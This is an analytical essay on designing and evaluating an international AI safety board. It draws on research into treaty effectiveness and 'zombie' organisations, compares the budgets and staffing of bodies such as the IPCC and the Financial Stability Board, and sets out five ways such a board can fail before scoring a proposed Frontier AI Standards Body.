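A board can measure how long a hospital waits for a warning, but it is much harder to tell whether the board has made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI accident is 5% a year without a board and 2.5% with one. The chance of ten years without an accident would then be 60% without a board (0.95^10) and 78% with one (0.975^10), so a decade without an accident would be weak evidence that the board had worked. Older treaties and organisations offer more evidence, though it is less encouraging than supporters of new institutions might hope.

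### What treaties have achieved

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the first systematic review of quantitative research on the effects of treaties. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, describes how the team gathered 224 studies of treaties between more than two countries and converted the results to a common statistical scale, so that a change in pollution, for example, could be compared with a change in child labour. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance had measurable effects of the kind intended.

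In the other five fields, the team compared four features that negotiators can choose: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, showed promise of making a treaty more effective. This is evidence against relying on a board that would only monitor its members and publish what it found.

Treaties that states negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so part of this difference may come from the treaties' subject rather than the organisation. Effects also seemed to shrink as more countries joined the negotiations, perhaps because winning over each extra country required weaker wording.

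Some treaties may do harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, but linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may win diplomatic credit for signing a human rights treaty and face few consequences for breaking it. A government could use an AI safety declaration in the same way.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

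All such results are hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to sign. Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade, generally kept it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether they kept it because they had promised to or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins agreed that this selection bias is real but argued that a treaty can select willing states and still change their behavior. They also disputed von Stein's statistical method.

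An AI board would have the same problem. Suppose its members tested 40% of their frontier models before release in the year before the board opened, and 80% three years later. If testing in similar countries outside the board rose from 40% to 65% over the same period, only 15 points of the members' 40-point gain could be credited to the board, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Most frontier developers are in two countries, so there may be no similar group to compare.

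Selection probably also makes enforcement look more effective than it is, since a government will more readily accept penalties for breaking a rule it already intends to keep. And the success of trade treaties does not prove that trade penalties would make a safety agreement work. Governments usually want the exports that a trade treaty brings, whereas they would have to give something up to pause AI development.

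The older bodies that AI proposals copy are also a poor sample. There are only about five, and designers know about them because they survived. Designers can't tell whether an expert secretariat or a small council helped these bodies survive without knowing how many failed organisations had the same feature.

### Organisations that exist in name only

*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) covers 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013, including ones that failed. It classes an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as expected from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. It classes an organisation as a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less than expected, and as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations left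 it out or called it inactive.

About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These are shares across all the years, because an organisation could change category. For example, the Arab Maghreb Union became a zombie in 1994 and was alive again in 2013, after its members had resumed meeting. More organisations disappear over a longer period. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had died.

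Gray explains the difference by staffing. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real authority and worked in a city where skilled people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The link with authority may run partly the other way, since governments might give more of it to an organisation that is already doing well.

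The percentages are weak evidence of an AI board's chances, because all 70 organisations dealt with trade. Gray could also compare results with economists' estimates of how much two countries would normally trade, whereas nobody can estimate how many AI accidents would happen without a board.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026), a later framework, needs no such estimate because it compares an organisation's meetings and outputs with its own recent past. If meetings continue while outputs fall, the organisation is stagnating, and if both fall for long enough, it is in decline. New kinds of output suggest that it is adapting. By this test the network of AI safety institutes looks healthy, since it still meets and has added written guidance to its joint exercises. But Gray warns that a busy organisation may achieve little.

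A board that produces little may still be worth keeping. The OECD's predecessor, founded in 1948 to coordinate American aid under the Marshall Plan, lost its main purpose when the aid ended. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. A rule that closed an AI board after two unproductive years could eliminate a forum that governments would need after an accident.

### What it takes to set up and run a board

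The setting-up time in the table runs from the first official step towards each body until it began work or its treaty took effect. For civil aviation, the first step was the signing of the treaty. The figures for aviation, nuclear energy and the British institute are approximate.

| Body | Setting-up time | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: IPCC | 18 months (1987–88) | About a dozen, plus volunteer authors | CHF 6.9 million spent in 2025 |
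| Finance: Financial Stability Board | 5 months (2008–09) | 38 | CHF 15.2 million in 2025–26 |
| Aviation: ICAO | 28 months (1944–47) | 700 | C$120 million |
| Nuclear energy: IAEA | 43 months (1953–57) | 2,500 | Over €400 million |
| AI: Britain's AI Security Institute | 7 months (2023) | Over 100 technical staff | $80 million |

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board quickly by enlarging an existing forum during a crisis. The two treaty bodies took years, and a new treaty might take longer today. Microsoft observes that formal treaties had a better chance of gaining support when ICAO was formed, at the end of the Second World War.

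Bodies that mostly read and discuss are cheap to run. The one that sends inspectors around the world costs far more, and testing is expensive too. The British institute spends several times as much as the IPCC and the Financial Stability Board combined, so a board that tested models itself could not run on an IPCC budget.

The smaller budgets also leave out a lot. According to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, pays for nearly all the board's operations and provides its offices, accounting and computer services for free. Their current agreement runs until January 2028 and then renews automatically for five years, but either side can end it with a year's notice.

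The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and these are falling. In 2025 it received CHF 3.8 million, little more than half of what it spent. IPCC (2026) projections put normal spending at CHF 8.8 million, 9.8 million and 7.6 million over the next three years. It began 2026 with CHF 14.7 million, so if contributions stayed at the 2025 level, by the end of 2028 it would have

14.7 + (3 × 3.8) − (8.8 + 9.8 + 7.6) = −CHF 0.1 million.

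Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes the decline partly to the loss of American funding. PINA, a Pacific news agency, reported that by mid-2026 the panel had received only 19% of that year's approved budget. An AI board could avoid this by fixing each member's contribution in its founding agreement, though a member that stopped paying would still leave a gap.

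### Five ways to fail

#### Capture by companies

A board that needs a company's permission to test its models will hesitate to offend it. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An early sign of capture would be evaluators quietly accepting less access than they had to the previous model. Another would be staff regularly leaving the board to work for companies whose models they had tested.

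FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, tries to prevent capture by requiring public governors to outnumber those from the industry. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own. An AI board would also need a legal right of access, company fees set by a fixed formula, and a ban of perhaps two years on staff joining a company they had tested. The first two require legislation. The ban would put off recruits, because much of the expertise is in the industry and many testers will want to work there later.

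#### A veto on every hard decision

When every member must agree, a difficult question may return at meeting after meeting. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* reports that IPCC members could not agree on a timetable for their next assessment when they met in Bangkok in March 2026. They also postponed a review of the panel's procedures that is supposed to happen every five years. Volunteer authors had to plan hundreds of hours of work without knowing exactly when their reports were due.

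A board could count how often it postpones each item. After the second postponement, the staff's proposal could take effect unless a majority voted against it. A government that lost the vote might ignore the decision, so the rule suits timetables and test methods better than orders to companies.

#### Reports that nobody acts on

A growing list of unanswered recommendations is an early sign that a board is not working. A board should therefore publish the share of its recommendations that members carry out within a year, rather than the number of reports it issues. Its founding agreement could also require the responsible regulator to answer each serious finding within 30 days, by acting or by publicly explaining why it will not.

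Regulators would have to spend time on these replies, even when the findings turned out to be wrong. The board might also start to make vague or easy recommendations to improve its figures. Transparency alone achieved little in Hoffman and Poirier's review, so a duty to reply will probably work better if ignoring it has consequences, such as losing access to other members' test results.

#### Pay too low to hire experts

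AI companies have offered some researchers millions of dollars a year. A public body cannot match that, but it can notice when its first-choice candidates keep declining offers or posts stay empty. According to a review quoted in Gray's 2018 study, young professionals at the Caribbean Community, a regional trade organisation, tended to stay only long enough to improve their CVs, and many of its most senior staff were past retirement age.

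The Financial Stability Board employs most of its staff through the Bank for International Settlements, on that bank's salary scale. Each of these employees cost about CHF 350,000 in 2025–26, including pensions, insurance and tax reimbursements. An AI board could also use a host institution's generous pay scale and choose a city where researchers already live. But if it paid 50 evaluators CHF 300,000 more than ordinary officials, the extra cost would be CHF 15 million a year, about as much as the Financial Stability Board's whole budget. Borrowing staff from companies would be cheaper but would bring back the risk of capture.

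#### Standards that lag behind the models

A test has stopped being useful when nearly every new model gets close to full marks. The board should also worry if it takes longer to approve a test than developers take to release their next model.

Each required test could expire after a year unless technical staff renewed it. Governments would set only the aim, such as preventing a model from helping a novice make a biological weapon, and would lose control of details that can matter a great deal to their companies. Frequent changes would also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, unless the board paid to run both the old and new tests for a while.

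### Scoring a proposal

Seven questions cover most of these weaknesses. A proposal gets 2 points for each question it clearly satisfies, 1 if it does so partly or only later, and 0 if it does not or leaves the matter open.

The example is the Frontier AI Standards Body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026. The United States would lead it, so it is not an international board in the full sense, but the proposal is more detailed than Canada's, and the body's standards would affect other countries. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The scores are based on the Council on Foreign Relations' description of the proposal.

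| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can it examine a model if the developer objects? | 1 | Review is voluntary at first, and later a condition of release in the United States |
| Is its income safe if it criticises a company? | 0 | The model it follows relies on industry money, and the details are open |
| Can it act if its most powerful member objects? | 0 | The United States would lead it, with no stated limit on American control |
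| Must someone act on a bad result? | 1 | Companies would eventually have to take part, but it is unclear whether they would have to pass |
| Can it hire and keep good testers? | 1 | Industry money could pay for them, but there is no settled plan |
| Can its tests keep up with the models? | 1 | It would test before release, but later changes to a model are not clearly covered |
| Will outsiders be able to tell whether it works? | 0 | It has no stated baseline or target |

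The total is 4 out of 14. That is harsh for a proposal that was only an outline, and the total matters less than which questions scored 0. A scientific panel could score 0 on the first and fourth questions and still be useful, because it doesn't examine or block unreleased models. A body meant to keep dangerous models off the market needs to score above 0 on both. The plan for a company-run authority without government oversight would score 0 on both, since no law would compel a developer to submit a model or respond to a bad result.

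The last question would be the easiest to settle. Under Hassabis's proposal, review becomes compulsory once the process has been shown to work, so somebody has to decide what counts as proof. Before opening, the body could publish how many frontier models already undergo independent testing before release, how many dangerous flaws those tests have found and how many of those flaws developers have fixed. It could also state which figures would justify compulsory review, and ask auditors with no financial ties to the companies to check them.
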